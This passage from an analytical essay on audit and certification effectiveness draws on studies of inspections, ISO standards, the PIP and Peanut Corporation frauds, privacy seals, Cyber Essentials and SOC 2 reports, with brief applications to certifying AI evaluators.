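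The likely reason is that the extra inspectors went to the wrong places. They found fewer extreme violators than inspectors the regulator assigned. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues used a model of the regulator's decisions to estimate that the inspections it assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. This estimate comes from simulations based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding on compliance.

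Certifiers spread their visits much more evenly than the Gujarati regulator did. An organisation that has never had a serious problem and one that barely passed both get a yearly audit. Certifiers could probably prevent more harm by visiting the second kind more often, but they would first have to identify those organisations. The regulator's information was poor too, and the researchers think better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

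### Injuries after random inspections in California

Random inspections appear to have worked better in California. The state's workplace safety regulator chose some inspections at random, so *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. All belonged to single-plant firms.

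In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms went on to have 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the firms that were not inspected. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages, or drove firms out of business.

In the earlier Californian study of ISO 9001, injury rates fell slightly but costs did not, which underreporting could explain. Here, costs fell by more than injuries, so the average cost per injury fell by about a fifth. The fall in injuries is therefore harder to dismiss as a change in reporting, although the cost figure is probably less precise than the injury figure.

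Choosing workplaces for inspection at random also avoids the most persistent problem in research on safety certificates, which is that managers who were already improving safety may be the ones who apply. The estimated 9% reduction is smaller than the 20% that Viswanathan and colleagues found after OHSAS 18001 certification. Selection may explain some of the difference, but certification also involves months of preparation and annual audits, so it could well improve safety more than a single inspection does.

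It is harder to say why random inspections did so much more in California than in Gujarat. One possibility is that the Californian employers had more to gain from fixing what inspectors found, because fewer injuries mean lower insurance costs and fewer absences. A Gujarati factory that treats its waste water pays for the treatment, but most of the benefit goes to people downstream. Unless the factory is dirty enough to risk closure, an extra inspection may not make treatment worth paying for. This explanation would fit the record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which seems to have prevented accidents but not pollution.

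A certifier's auditors might not have the same effect as the Californian inspectors, whom employers didn't choose, pay or agree a date with. But the findings suggest that outside scrutiny can reduce injuries even without a management system standard or a certificate. If so, some of the effect that researchers attribute to safety standards may come from the scrutiny itself.

### Hospital deaths while inspectors are in the building

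Inspectors from the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, arrive unannounced and stay for several days. Staff know that a visit is due but not which week it will be. Because the timing is close to random, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used the visits as a natural experiment in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*. They compared Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

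The data covered 1.7 million patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, or roughly two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% during inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced that gap to 0.38 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small.

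Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the number of patients admitted or the length of their stays, either of which might have explained this result. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suggest that staff concentrate harder and face fewer interruptions when inspectors are around, but they don't know which changes in behaviour mattered.

If the effect is real, staff presumably already knew how to give slightly safer care, and being watched by inspectors got them to do it. Healthcare Dive mentions an estimate that keeping up this vigilance all year could prevent 3,600 deaths, but that assumes staff can work every week as they do during an inspection.

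The study doesn't measure the lasting value of accreditation. If an inspection permanently improved a hospital, death rates would stay low in the following weeks, which would shrink the gap that Barnett and colleagues were looking for. They found a temporary change, which means that inspectors see a hospital when it is a little safer than it is in the ordinary weeks when most patients are admitted.

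This should be a bigger problem when auditors agree the date in advance, as certifiers of management systems do. An organisation with a month's notice can be at its best by the time the auditors arrive. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues note that a plant could run its pollution controls or turn down its boiler for the day. The colleges' unannounced visits were harder to prepare for.

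Advance notice can also do some good, since an organisation may use the time to make lasting repairs. This is consistent with the violation records of large manufacturers, which improved mostly in the two years before they obtained a safety certificate. An announced audit may therefore do more for safety when people prepare by fixing hazards, such as a broken machine guard, than when they are only asked to be careful on the day.

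Of the studies here, only the factory audits directly compare visits with and without notice. Short and colleagues found that unannounced audits recorded 0.2 more violations on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Several weeks' warning may not help a factory much with a missing emergency exit, which takes building work to fix. It probably helps more with problems that depend on how carefully people are working that day.

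## How firms become certified without changing their practice

An organisation that works more carefully while auditors are watching may go back to its old habits when they leave. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts this wherever outsiders find results hard to judge. Researchers have looked for it mainly by asking people at certified organisations how they use the standard. Two criminal cases also involved companies that had good audit results while hiding dangerous products.

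### Holding a certificate and using the standard

Two factories with the same certificate can use the standard differently. In one, operators look up the procedure when a machine jams, and engineers rewrite procedures that don't work. In the other, the procedures stay in a binder until the quality manager takes it out for the audit.

In a 2005 survey of companies certified to ISO 9000, the management researchers Naveh and Marcus asked separately about installing the standard and about using it. The companies whose operations gained an advantage were those that used the standard in daily practice and treated it as a prompt for further changes. Better operations did not necessarily bring better business results. *The effects of administrative innovation implementation on performance* (Naveh, Meilich and Marcus, 2006) treats the adoption of new management practices as organisational learning.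 This view is useful for certification because a company can meet the requirements on the day of the audit long before its staff have learned anything from them.

The same distinction may help explain why studies of ISO 14001 disagree about pollution. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared certified facilities with uncertified ones and assessed how well each certified facility had implemented the standard. Overall, the two groups' environmental performance did not differ significantly. Only the facilities that had implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes those that had implemented it badly as having put little time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems.

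An average can easily hide a difference like this. If 25 of 100 certified plants use the standard properly and emit 20% less as a result, while the other 75 change nothing, certified plants emit only 5% less on average. A study of a few hundred plants could well miss that reduction. The researcher would then report that ISO 14001 has no clear effect, even though it had a large effect at the plants that used it properly.

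But Aravind and Christmann's result doesn't prove that using the standard reduced emissions. Facilities chose how much effort to put into it, just as they chose whether to certify, so selection could still explain the result. The facilities that took the standard seriously might have reduced their emissions without it.

The finding is more damaging to the certificate as a signal, because both kinds of plant have the same certificate and customers usually can't see how well a plant runs its system. A separate survey also found that certified American facilities had implemented ISO 14001 in very different ways. Those that had built it into their daily operations were more likely to report improved environmental performance.

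### What people say when they are away from work

Much of this research relies on self-reports. The person who fills in the questionnaire is often the manager responsible for the certificate, who has an obvious reason to describe the system as useful. That manager may also rate both how thoroughly the organisation uses the standard and how well it performs. Being optimistic or disgruntled will shift both ratings in the same direction, so they will be correlated even if the standard does nothing.

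*The case for ISO 9000* surveyed more than 100 quality managers and representatives at certified British organisations. It argued that earlier surveys had too often asked managers with little daily experience of the standard. Most of the quality managers were content with ISO 9000's contribution to quality improvement and dismissed many of the usual criticisms. They certainly knew the system better than their directors did, but they also had more to lose by calling it a waste of time.

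For *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage*, Boiral (2003) held almost 50 interviews with managers and employees away from their workplaces. Their opinions differed sharply and were often critical, and many gave the standard only superficial support. Boiral sorted them into quality enthusiasts, dissidents and "ceremonial integrators", who went along with the system without much belief in it. Certification appeared to be a rite of passage that each group handled differently.

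People in Boiral's studies described writing or updating documents shortly before the auditors came, and Boiral later compared this to students cramming for an exam. Late paperwork doesn't always mean nobody did the work. A maintenance team may check a press every month but fill in all twelve checklists in December, which leaves no records for anyone to use earlier in the year.

Researchers could measure this kind of cramming objectively, because electronic documents usually have a history showing when staff created and changed them. If most of a year's entries date from the two weeks before the audit, the firm probably maintains the system for the auditors. The same check would work well on an AI evaluator, whose test protocols should predate the results they are supposed to govern.

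Some interviewees, the quality enthusiasts, thought the standard had improved their work, and they may have been right. But Boiral notes that they often repeated the success stories that managers tell about quality programmes. Praise for the standard is therefore as hard to interpret in an interview as in a questionnaire. A specific change that someone else could verify would be more convincing, such as a fault that hasn't recurred since an internal audit found it.

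Interviews like these are good for learning how people get through an audit, but fifty people are too few to estimate what share of certified organisations behave this way. The interviews also don't explain why some organisations take the standard seriously. Boiral and Roy (2007), in *ISO 9000*, extended the classification to four groups based on organisations' motives for certifying: quality enthusiasts, ISO integrators, ritual integrators and dissidents. Firms that certify under outside pressure don't necessarily become ritual integrators. A supplier that certifies because its largest customer insists may still find the procedures useful, and the customer may check that it follows them.

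### When firms keep their promises

Research on ISO-certified firms in China found that customers influenced how much of the standard the firms followed in practice. Firms chose how far to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from them.

Monitoring and penalties both affect whether a supplier has reason to follow its procedures. Suppose following them properly costs the supplier 60 a year, and it would lose 300 if its main customer caught it ignoring them and left. Following them is then worthwhile if the chance of getting caught each year is more than one in five. If the customer would only send a stern letter, which costs the supplier 30 in extra paperwork, following them would not be worthwhile even if the supplier were certain to be caught. When a buyer demands a certificate and checks nothing else, the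 chance of getting caught depends entirely on the certifier's audit.

More outside pressure may not always lead to more serious implementation. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek companies during the country's economic crisis, argues that the strength of this pressure affects how deeply a company absorbs the standard, though perhaps not linearly. This seems plausible, since mild pressure may be enough to make a struggling company buy a certificate but not enough to make it spend money on anything else.

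The best evidence on the role of regulators concerns companies' promises to police themselves, rather than certification. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing their own compliance under a scheme that reduced penalties for companies that found and disclosed their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which facilities went on to comply better.

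Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible, even though close surveillance is itself a kind of threat. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty has what it wanted once the regulator accepts the promise, while regular inspections give it a continuing reason to keep it.

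Selection could also explain part of the second finding, because facilities that volunteer without a threat are probably already more willing to change. Either way, the finding is a reason for caution about compulsory certification, which will bring in many organisations that only want to avoid the penalty for not certifying.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement, and that its ability to reform struggling organisations is seriously limited. This fits the Mexican research on ISO 14001, in which recently fined plants were more likely to certify but certification had no clear effect on later fines. It is probably a mistake for a regulator to accept a certificate in place of inspections from an organisation with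 a bad record.

### The implants with the wrong gel

In the studies so far, symbolic adoption has mostly meant that firms neglected the standard they had adopted. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, however, used its quality system to cover up a fraud. Around 300,000 women received its implants.

To sell implants in the European Union, PIP needed approval from a "notified body", a certifier that a member state has designated to assess products such as medical devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which assessed PIP's quality system and the implant's design file. The file specified a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP did not hire TÜV Rheinland to test the implants coming off the production line.

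PIP filled most of its breast implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. Jean-Claude Mas, the company's founder, admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide this from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Employees knew when the auditors were coming, so before each visit they removed the containers of unapproved material and the records that mentioned it.

In a 2017 ruling on questions arising from a German patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, the Court of Justice of the European Union described the certifier's audits of PIP. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP several times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never examined its business records or had the implants tested. European law allowed the certifier to make unannounced visits and, where necessary, carry out tests during them.

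French inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010, after surgeons reported that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. A British expert group later estimated that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as others, although it found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

Checks that might have caught PIP earlier are fairly easy to name. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved gel. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If it has bought only eight tonnes of the approved kind, most of the implants must contain something else. But PIP falsified its records, so the auditors might have needed to get the sales figures from the gel's supplier.

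PIP would have found it harder to evade tests of finished implants. If three in four implants contained the wrong gel, a random sample of three would have included at least one of them 63 times in 64. The sample would have had to come from hospitals or the warehouse, because PIP could have handed over three good implants, and the laboratory would have had to compare the gel with the approved material. An unannounced visit would also have helped if the auditors had gone to the room where staff mixed the gel.

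The Court of Justice ruled that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim, but the Paris Court of Appeal decided in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

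In 2013, without waiting for the courts to agree, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years and check that each manufacturer's purchases of important materials match its output. A 2017 regulation made unannounced visits compulsory, at least once every five years. These checks are close to the ones that would have exposed PIP, so they should make the same fraud harder, but they may do less to prevent new kinds of fraud.

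### A superior rating for a contaminated plant

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) supplied peanuts and peanut paste to other food companies. In March 2008, an auditor from AIB International, a private company that inspects food plants, rated PCA's factory in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". The following winter, salmonella in PCA's products caused an outbreak with 714 confirmed illnesses. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the infection may have contributed to nine deaths.

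PCA paid for the audit and knew when it would take place. Kellogg, which used PCA's paste in its crackers, relied on AIB's audits to show that the factory was a suitable supplier. The auditor's job was to assess the condition of the plant and its food safety procedures, not to test the peanuts or swab the equipment for salmonella. The audit therefore did not establish that the paste was safe for Kellogg's customers to eat.

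When the FDA inspected the plant in January 2009, it used special legal powers to obtain PCA's test records. The company's own tests had found salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008. Sometimes the company ordered a second test, which came back negative, and then shipped the product. In other cases it shipped without waiting for a second result.

A second test is nearly worthless as a reason to clear a batch of peanuts that failed the first. Salmonella is spread unevenly through a batch, so a small sample can easily miss it. If a test detects it in only one out of five contaminated batches, a retest will clear four out of five of the batches that rightly failed the first time. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by rerunning a test until the model passes and recording only the last run.

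Prosecutors showed that PCA had also sent customers laboratory certificates declaring products free of salmonella when nobody had tested those products or when tests had found contamination. A jury convicted Stewart Parnell, the former president, in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. The quality assurance manager at Blakely also went to prison, for obstruction of justice. That manager would presumably have answered favourably if a survey had asked how well the system was working.

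Swabs from floors and equipment might have revealed the problem, since the FDA found salmonella inside the plant. It would have been even simpler for the auditor to get every test result directly from the laboratories. PCA could then have hidden a positive result only by using a laboratory that the auditor didn't know about. An unannounced visit would probably have helped less than at PIP, because salmonella is invisible and the incriminating evidence was in the company's files. The auditor might still have seen the leaks and dirt that the FDA reported.

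The auditor had good reason to ask about salmonella, because contaminated peanut butter from another factory in Georgia had caused a large outbreak a year earlier. But an auditor using a general checklist for food plants may not know which danger matters most in a particular plant. This problem of competence and scope would have existed even if PCA had been honest.

Nestlé's own auditors visited PCA's plants in Blakely in 2002 and in Plainview, Texas, in 2006, where they found dead mice. Nestlé refused both times to buy from PCA. Its auditors worked for the buyer, whereas AIB's client was the supplier, and research on factory audits suggests that whom auditors work for can affect what they record. However, the visits took place years apart and partly at different plants, so they don't show that payment was the reason for the different results.

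### How common such failures are

The PIP and PCA cases show that a company can pass audits for years, or receive the highest rating, while its products are dangerous. PIP passed because its auditors didn't test the product and its staff had time to hide the evidence. PCA's auditor couldn't see results that the company withheld. Anyone designing a new certificate can ask whether the same tricks would work against it, and one well-documented case is reason enough to ask.

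We can't estimate from these two cases how often certified companies deceive their auditors. Both became famous because people were hurt, and investigators then reconstructed events in unusual detail. The record leaves out companies that deceived an auditor without causing a disaster, as well as companies that avoided a disaster because an audit made them fix something. There are so many certified organisations that a few scandals are compatible with almost any rate of symbolic adoption. Complaints about weak SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess how technology companies protect data, have the same limitation.

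Hindsight also makes the missed check look more obvious than it was. After the fraud came to light, it was clear that an auditor should have compared PIP's gel purchases with its output. Before 2010, that was one of hundreds of possible checks, most of which would have found nothing. The cost of a wider audit includes the cost of auditing all the honest companies.

Some evidence suggests that PIP was not typical even of its own industry. Medical device plants that were certified early did well in FDA inspections, which would be surprising if most had only been pretending to comply. In Gujarat, however, false audit reports were common, and researchers could say how common only because someone repeated the measurements. Getting a comparable figure for certificates would mean visiting randomly chosen certified organisations without warning and testing what they produce.

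## What happens when applicants choose what is certified

In what researchers call modular certification, an organisation is certified against a subset of criteria, which it chooses or which depends on what it does. If it can choose, it can keep its weak points out of the audit without breaking any rule, whereas Peanut Corporation of America had to hide its failed tests. Whether this misleads buyers depends on whether they can see what the organisation left out and what they conclude from the omission.

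### Two evaluators with the same badge

Suppose a certification scheme for AI evaluators has ten criteria. Evaluator A meets nine and evaluator B meets six. Each applies only for the criteria it meets, and both may then advertise themselves as "certified against all selected criteria".

| Criterion | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its test protocol in advance | Certified | Certified |
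| Records which version of a model it tested | Certified | Certified |
| Trains its staff | Certified | Certified |
| Keeps its test questions secret | Certified | Certified |
| Reports failed tests as well as passed ones | Certified | Certified |
| Can repeat its own results | Certified | Left out |
| Estimates the uncertainty in its results | Certified | Left out |
| Has outsiders review its methods | Certified | Left out |
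| Revises its tests as models improve | Certified | Left out |
| Works independently of the developer | Left out | Certified |

A buyer who sees only the badge can't tell that evaluator A chose and passed nine criteria while evaluator B chose and passed six. An evaluator that met only one criterion could hold the same badge, so the buyer learns only that the holder meets at least one of the ten.

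With the full list, the buyer can see that A meets more criteria and which ones they are. A buyer who needs repeatable results should prefer A, but one who is worried about developers influencing the results might prefer B, even though B meets only six criteria. Publishing the list would therefore be more useful than publishing only the number of criteria met.

The list still doesn't show why A left out independence. A may be a developer's own testing team, which could never meet that criterion and doesn't claim to, or it may be an outside firm that gets most of its income from one developer. A buyer would want to know which, so the scheme would also have to publish the reason for each omission and whether the auditor accepted it.

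### If readers assume the worst

A and B might publish their lists even if no rule required it. The economists Grossman and Milgrom separately explained why in 1981. They considered sellers who can prove the quality of their goods or stay silent, but can't lie. If buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst goods, any seller with something better gains by disclosing, so everyone but the worst does.

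Suppose each criterion in the example is worth 10 to buyers, and evaluators with the badge are equally likely to meet any number of criteria from one to ten. If nobody publishes a list, buyers expect an average of 5.5 criteria and pay 55. A can get 90 by publishing and B can get 60, so both do, along with every other evaluator that meets six or more. The remaining evaluators meet three on average, so buyers now pay 30 for a badge without a list, and evaluators that meet four or five criteria publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only evaluators that meet one criterion don't publish, so buyers can infer that an evaluator without a list meets just one.

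Now suppose buyers are more trusting, take "certified against all selected criteria" to mean about seven out of ten, and pay 70 for the badge. A still publishes, but B would lose 10 by publishing, so it doesn't, and neither does anyone else who meets six criteria or fewer. These evaluators meet 3.5 criteria on average, so buyers are paying 70 for work worth 35.

Unravelling can also stop early even when buyers are sceptical. An evaluator may leave out a criterion it meets because proving it isn't worth the auditor's fee, or because it doesn't know whether it would pass. Buyers who understand this won't assume the worst about every omission, so evaluators that would have failed can hide among those that had a good reason. Buyers also have to know that the omitted criteria exist, which they can't learn from a badge.

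### How sceptical people are in practice

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a laboratory game. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a closer guess, and the first earned more for a higher guess. If the theory held completely, the first player would report every number above 1, and the second would always guess 1 after silence.

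Instead, players reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence. Players who withheld numbers tended to expect generous guesses, and on average they were right, so withholding wasn't simply a mistake. For example, if players withhold every 1 and 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5. Someone who responds to silence by guessing 2.5 is too high on average, which gives even a player with a 2 a reason to withhold it.

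Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback. Most buyers of certified services are probably in that position, since they may never learn what a supplier left out or whether it mattered. Their task is also harder in one way, because they may not know that anything was left out, whereas everyone in the game knew there was a number to report. Unlike the laboratory volunteers, professional buyers can ask for the full list and refuse to deal with suppliers who won't provide it, but this only helps if they think to ask.

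### How existing schemes handle omissions

Until 2000, companies could choose between three quality standards. ISO 9001 covered design, production and servicing, ISO 9002 left out design, and ISO 9003 covered only final inspection and testing. A buyer who knew the standards could tell from the number on the certificate what the company had left out. In 2000, ISO merged them into one standard with rules on what an organisation may omit.

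Under the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, an organisation can treat a requirement as not applicable only if omitting it doesn't affect its ability or responsibility to supply products and services that conform. A workshop that makes parts from its customers' drawings can omit the requirements on design, but it can't omit the requirement to check parts just because its checks are poor. It must justify any omission in writing, and the certifier's auditors review the justification. The certificate lists the activities it covers, so an attentive buyer may notice that it mentions manufacturing but not design. The justification usually stays in the company's files.

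ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for information security, gives applicants more choice. Every certified organisation has to assess its security risks, audit itself and meet the other management requirements, but it selects its own security controls, such as backups, encryption and background checks on staff. It must compare its selection with the standard's list of controls (93 in the 2022 edition) and write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and justifies those it leaves out.

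Auditors check whether these choices follow from the organisation's risk assessment, so it can't leave out a control just because it would fail it. But the organisation carries out the risk assessment itself and decides how much risk to accept. An auditor who spends a few days there may find it hard to argue that managers have underestimated a danger in their own business. The certificate identifies the version of the statement, but outsiders usually have to ask for the document, and some companies share it only under a confidentiality agreement. The organisation can also limit the certificate to part of itself, such as one data centre, which doesn't help customers whose records are in another.

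For a SOC 2 report, an accountant checks a company's data protection against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Every examination covers security, and the company can add any of four other categories (availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), which allows 16 combinations. AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki argues in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a podcast from the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, that a single badge for every company with a SOC 2 report would wrongly imply that they had all done the same things. She also insists that SOC 2 is not a certification, although some vendors sell it as one.

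| Scheme | What the applicant can leave out | Who checks | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Requirements that don't affect its ability to supply conforming products; some sites or activities | The certifier's auditors | The activities and sites covered, but usually not the justification |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Controls that its risk assessment doesn't call for; parts of the organisation | The certifier's auditors | The scope and the version of the statement of applicability, but usually not the statement |
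| SOC 2 | Up to four categories; some systems | The client chooses the categories, and the accountant checks omissions within them | The categories, controls, tests and results, if they are entitled to the report |

A reader of a full SOC 2 report can see far more than a reader of an ISO certificate. If a criterion in one of the chosen categories doesn't apply, the company has to say so in the report and explain why. But accountants restrict these reports to specified parties who know enough about the system to understand them, so everyone else sees only a logo on a website.

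### Why choice can still be worth having

Requiring every applicant to meet every criterion would waste a lot of work. A company that rents all its computing from a cloud provider has no server room to protect from fire. If it has to write a fire safety procedure for one anyway, staff will probably read it only before an audit.

An all-or-nothing certificate can also hide information. Neither A nor B would pass an audit that required all ten criteria, so a buyer couldn't tell A from an evaluator that met none. If A can choose what is certified, it can prove nine good practices now and add the tenth later. This option may matter even more to small organisations, which can pay to prove the few things their customers care about instead of waiting until they can afford the whole audit.

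A short fixed list is another way to keep costs down. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, people suggested many more controls while the scheme was being designed. The designers asked whether each would make a tangible difference against internet attacks that use publicly known tools. They also recognised that a longer list would be harder and more expensive for organisations, and kept it to five.

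A certificate holder can't exclude firewalls from the assessment just because its own are weak, so buyers don't need to ask which controls a certificate covers, though they may still need to ask which part of the organisation it covers. A fixed list of controls that suits most organisations fairly well may suit some badly. In Tech Monitor, the security executive Thomas Owen complains that the scheme has not kept up with remote working and that such a prescriptive standard needs to change faster.

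Certification is still uncommon among small businesses despite its low cost. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, reports that 31% of large British businesses held the certificate in 2023, compared with only 0.2% of businesses with fewer than ten staff.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

If the certifier checks very little, letting organisations decide whether to apply can do more damage than letting them pick the criteria. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals meant to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

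The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so harmless hobby pages, which have no use for a seal, don't fully explain it. Edelman attributes it to adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to apply. An unknown site that plans to abuse its visitors' trust gains far more from a seal than a famous shop does. In Spence's theory, such applicants stay out when passing takes more money or effort than the seal is worth to them. TRUSTe's seal apparently took too little of either to deter them. The same study found that search engines' advertisements tended to lead to less safe sites than the ordinary results did, which fits the same explanation because advertisers also choose to take part.

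Most sites with the seal may still have been trustworthy. If 3% of uncertified sites were untrustworthy, a rate slightly more than twice as high would still leave over 90% of certified sites trustworthy. But a visitor who saw the seal had reason to trust the site less, not more.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman. The 88% that passed could still have been worse than the sites that never applied, and the required changes could have been as small as rewording a privacy policy.

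TRUSTe could have defended itself better by arguing that Edelman measured something different from what it certified. TRUSTe described its standards as based on informed choice about the use of personal information, while Edelman used data on how safe websites were. A site could keep its privacy promises and still offer harmful downloads, in which case the seal was accurate and visitors misunderstood its scope. But TRUSTe didn't always check that sites kept their promises, which weakens this defence. In 2014 it settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped its yearly review of certified sites more than 1,000 times.

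A stricter seal seems to have done better. The conference version of the study, Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that the seal from BBBOnline, a rival scheme with somewhat tougher requirements, appeared to have some limited value. Sites chose which seal to apply for, so the comparison doesn't show that the tougher requirements alone explain the difference. These findings are evidence about which sites applied and were certified, not evidence that a seal made any site worse.

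### Information security certificates and breaches

Good comparisons of security breaches before and after ISO/IEC 27001 certification are hard to find. As with ISO 9001, researchers can get a company's accounts much more easily than a full record of its failures. Like injury records, breach records can also mislead, because a certified company may notice more of its breaches.

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials. With so few organisations, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 55%. Still, it is surprising that so many organisations with the more demanding certificate lacked some of the basic controls.

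The organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but reported lacking basic controls needn't have broken any rule. Cyber Essentials sets specific technical requirements, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 lets each organisation decide how to treat its own risks and which departments to include. An organisation might decide in its risk assessment that installing urgent software updates within a month is fast enough, and so fail a scheme that allows only two weeks. Some survey respondents may also have been unsure what their technical staff do. But a buyer who assumes that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate guarantees basic controls would often be wrong.

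### Do fewer insurance claims mean fewer attacks?

Cyber Essentials seems to have the best outcome evidence of any of these schemes. Pye Tait Consulting cites an estimate, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations make 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance available to certificate holders.

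Selection could account for much of this, because careful organisations might have made few claims even without the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting reports the percentage without giving the number of claims or adjusting for organisation size or industry, so readers can't tell how much of the difference certification caused.

The insurance itself adds to the difficulty. The free policy pays up to £25,000 and is available only to organisations that are based in the UK, have a turnover below £20 million, certify their whole organisation and opt in. Some users told the evaluators that they already had larger policies elsewhere, and after a serious attack they would presumably claim on those. That would reduce claims on the free policy without any reduction in attacks. Uncertified customers, by contrast, presumably bought their cover because they were worried about needing it.

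The evaluation can't settle the matter because it didn't count attacks, which are infrequent and which victims often don't report. It compared survey answers from 606 current and former certificate holders with answers from 516 organisations that had never held one, and matched the two groups only on size and nation. Certifiers passed the survey on to their own clients, so the sample of holders wasn't random.

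Holders also said that they would probably have put the controls in place without certification. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (fully), their average answers ranged from 8.4 for security updates to 9.2 for firewalls. If they are right, certification changed little. The evaluators suspect overconfidence, which is plausible because few managers would admit in a government survey that they would have gone without a firewall.

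Interviews revealed more specific changes. One large company discovered through the scheme that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody had been tracking. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts in England, now installs security updates within 14 days. Such changes are easy to verify, but they don't show how many other holders changed anything.

The controls themselves probably work well. Such and colleagues tested them against 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, and found that they dealt with 99%. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized businesses, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the weaknesses and partly dealt with another 29%. Using the controls protects an organisation whether or not it has a certificate. In a 2023 government survey, 61% of large businesses said they followed all five controls, about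 twice the share that held the certificate.

So certification very likely prevents some attacks at organisations that would otherwise have neglected the basics, but its effect on the average holder is probably well below 80%. About a third of holders said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. An insurer could learn a good deal about the effect by comparing these organisations' claims before and after certification, since they certified because of the requirement rather than because they were unusually careful.

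### SOC 2 reports from a template

SOC 2 lets clients choose their categories so that the examination fits their business. In 2026, the AICPA warned that some firms were producing nearly the same report for every client.

Dozens of technology companies now sell software that collects evidence for these examinations. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February, says this can save accountants and clients a lot of tedious work. But some vendors promise results within weeks or even hours, and refer their customers to networks of accounting firms that can meet those deadlines. Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, says any five reports from such a firm are identical except for the client's logo. In the April podcast, Pawlicki describes a worse problem, in which vendors allegedly promise a favourable opinion and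 draft the report themselves, and an accountant who did none of the work signs it.

The vendors can influence accountants much as the Gujarati plants influenced their auditors, even when the vendor isn't the accountant's client. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that threaten an accountant's independence, such as those that let a vendor set the fee for the examination, impose a deadline or charge the accountant for access to evidence. An accountant who gets most clients from one vendor also has a strong reason not to disappoint it. Some clauses forbid the vendor and accountant from disparaging each other, which could stop the accountant from telling a client about a problem with the vendor's software.

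A template is hard to spot in a single report, because standard wording and plausible tests can fit the client well enough. Comparing several reports makes it obvious, but a buyer normally has only the report on its own supplier. The restrictions on who may read SOC 2 reports protect confidential information, but they also make templates harder to detect.

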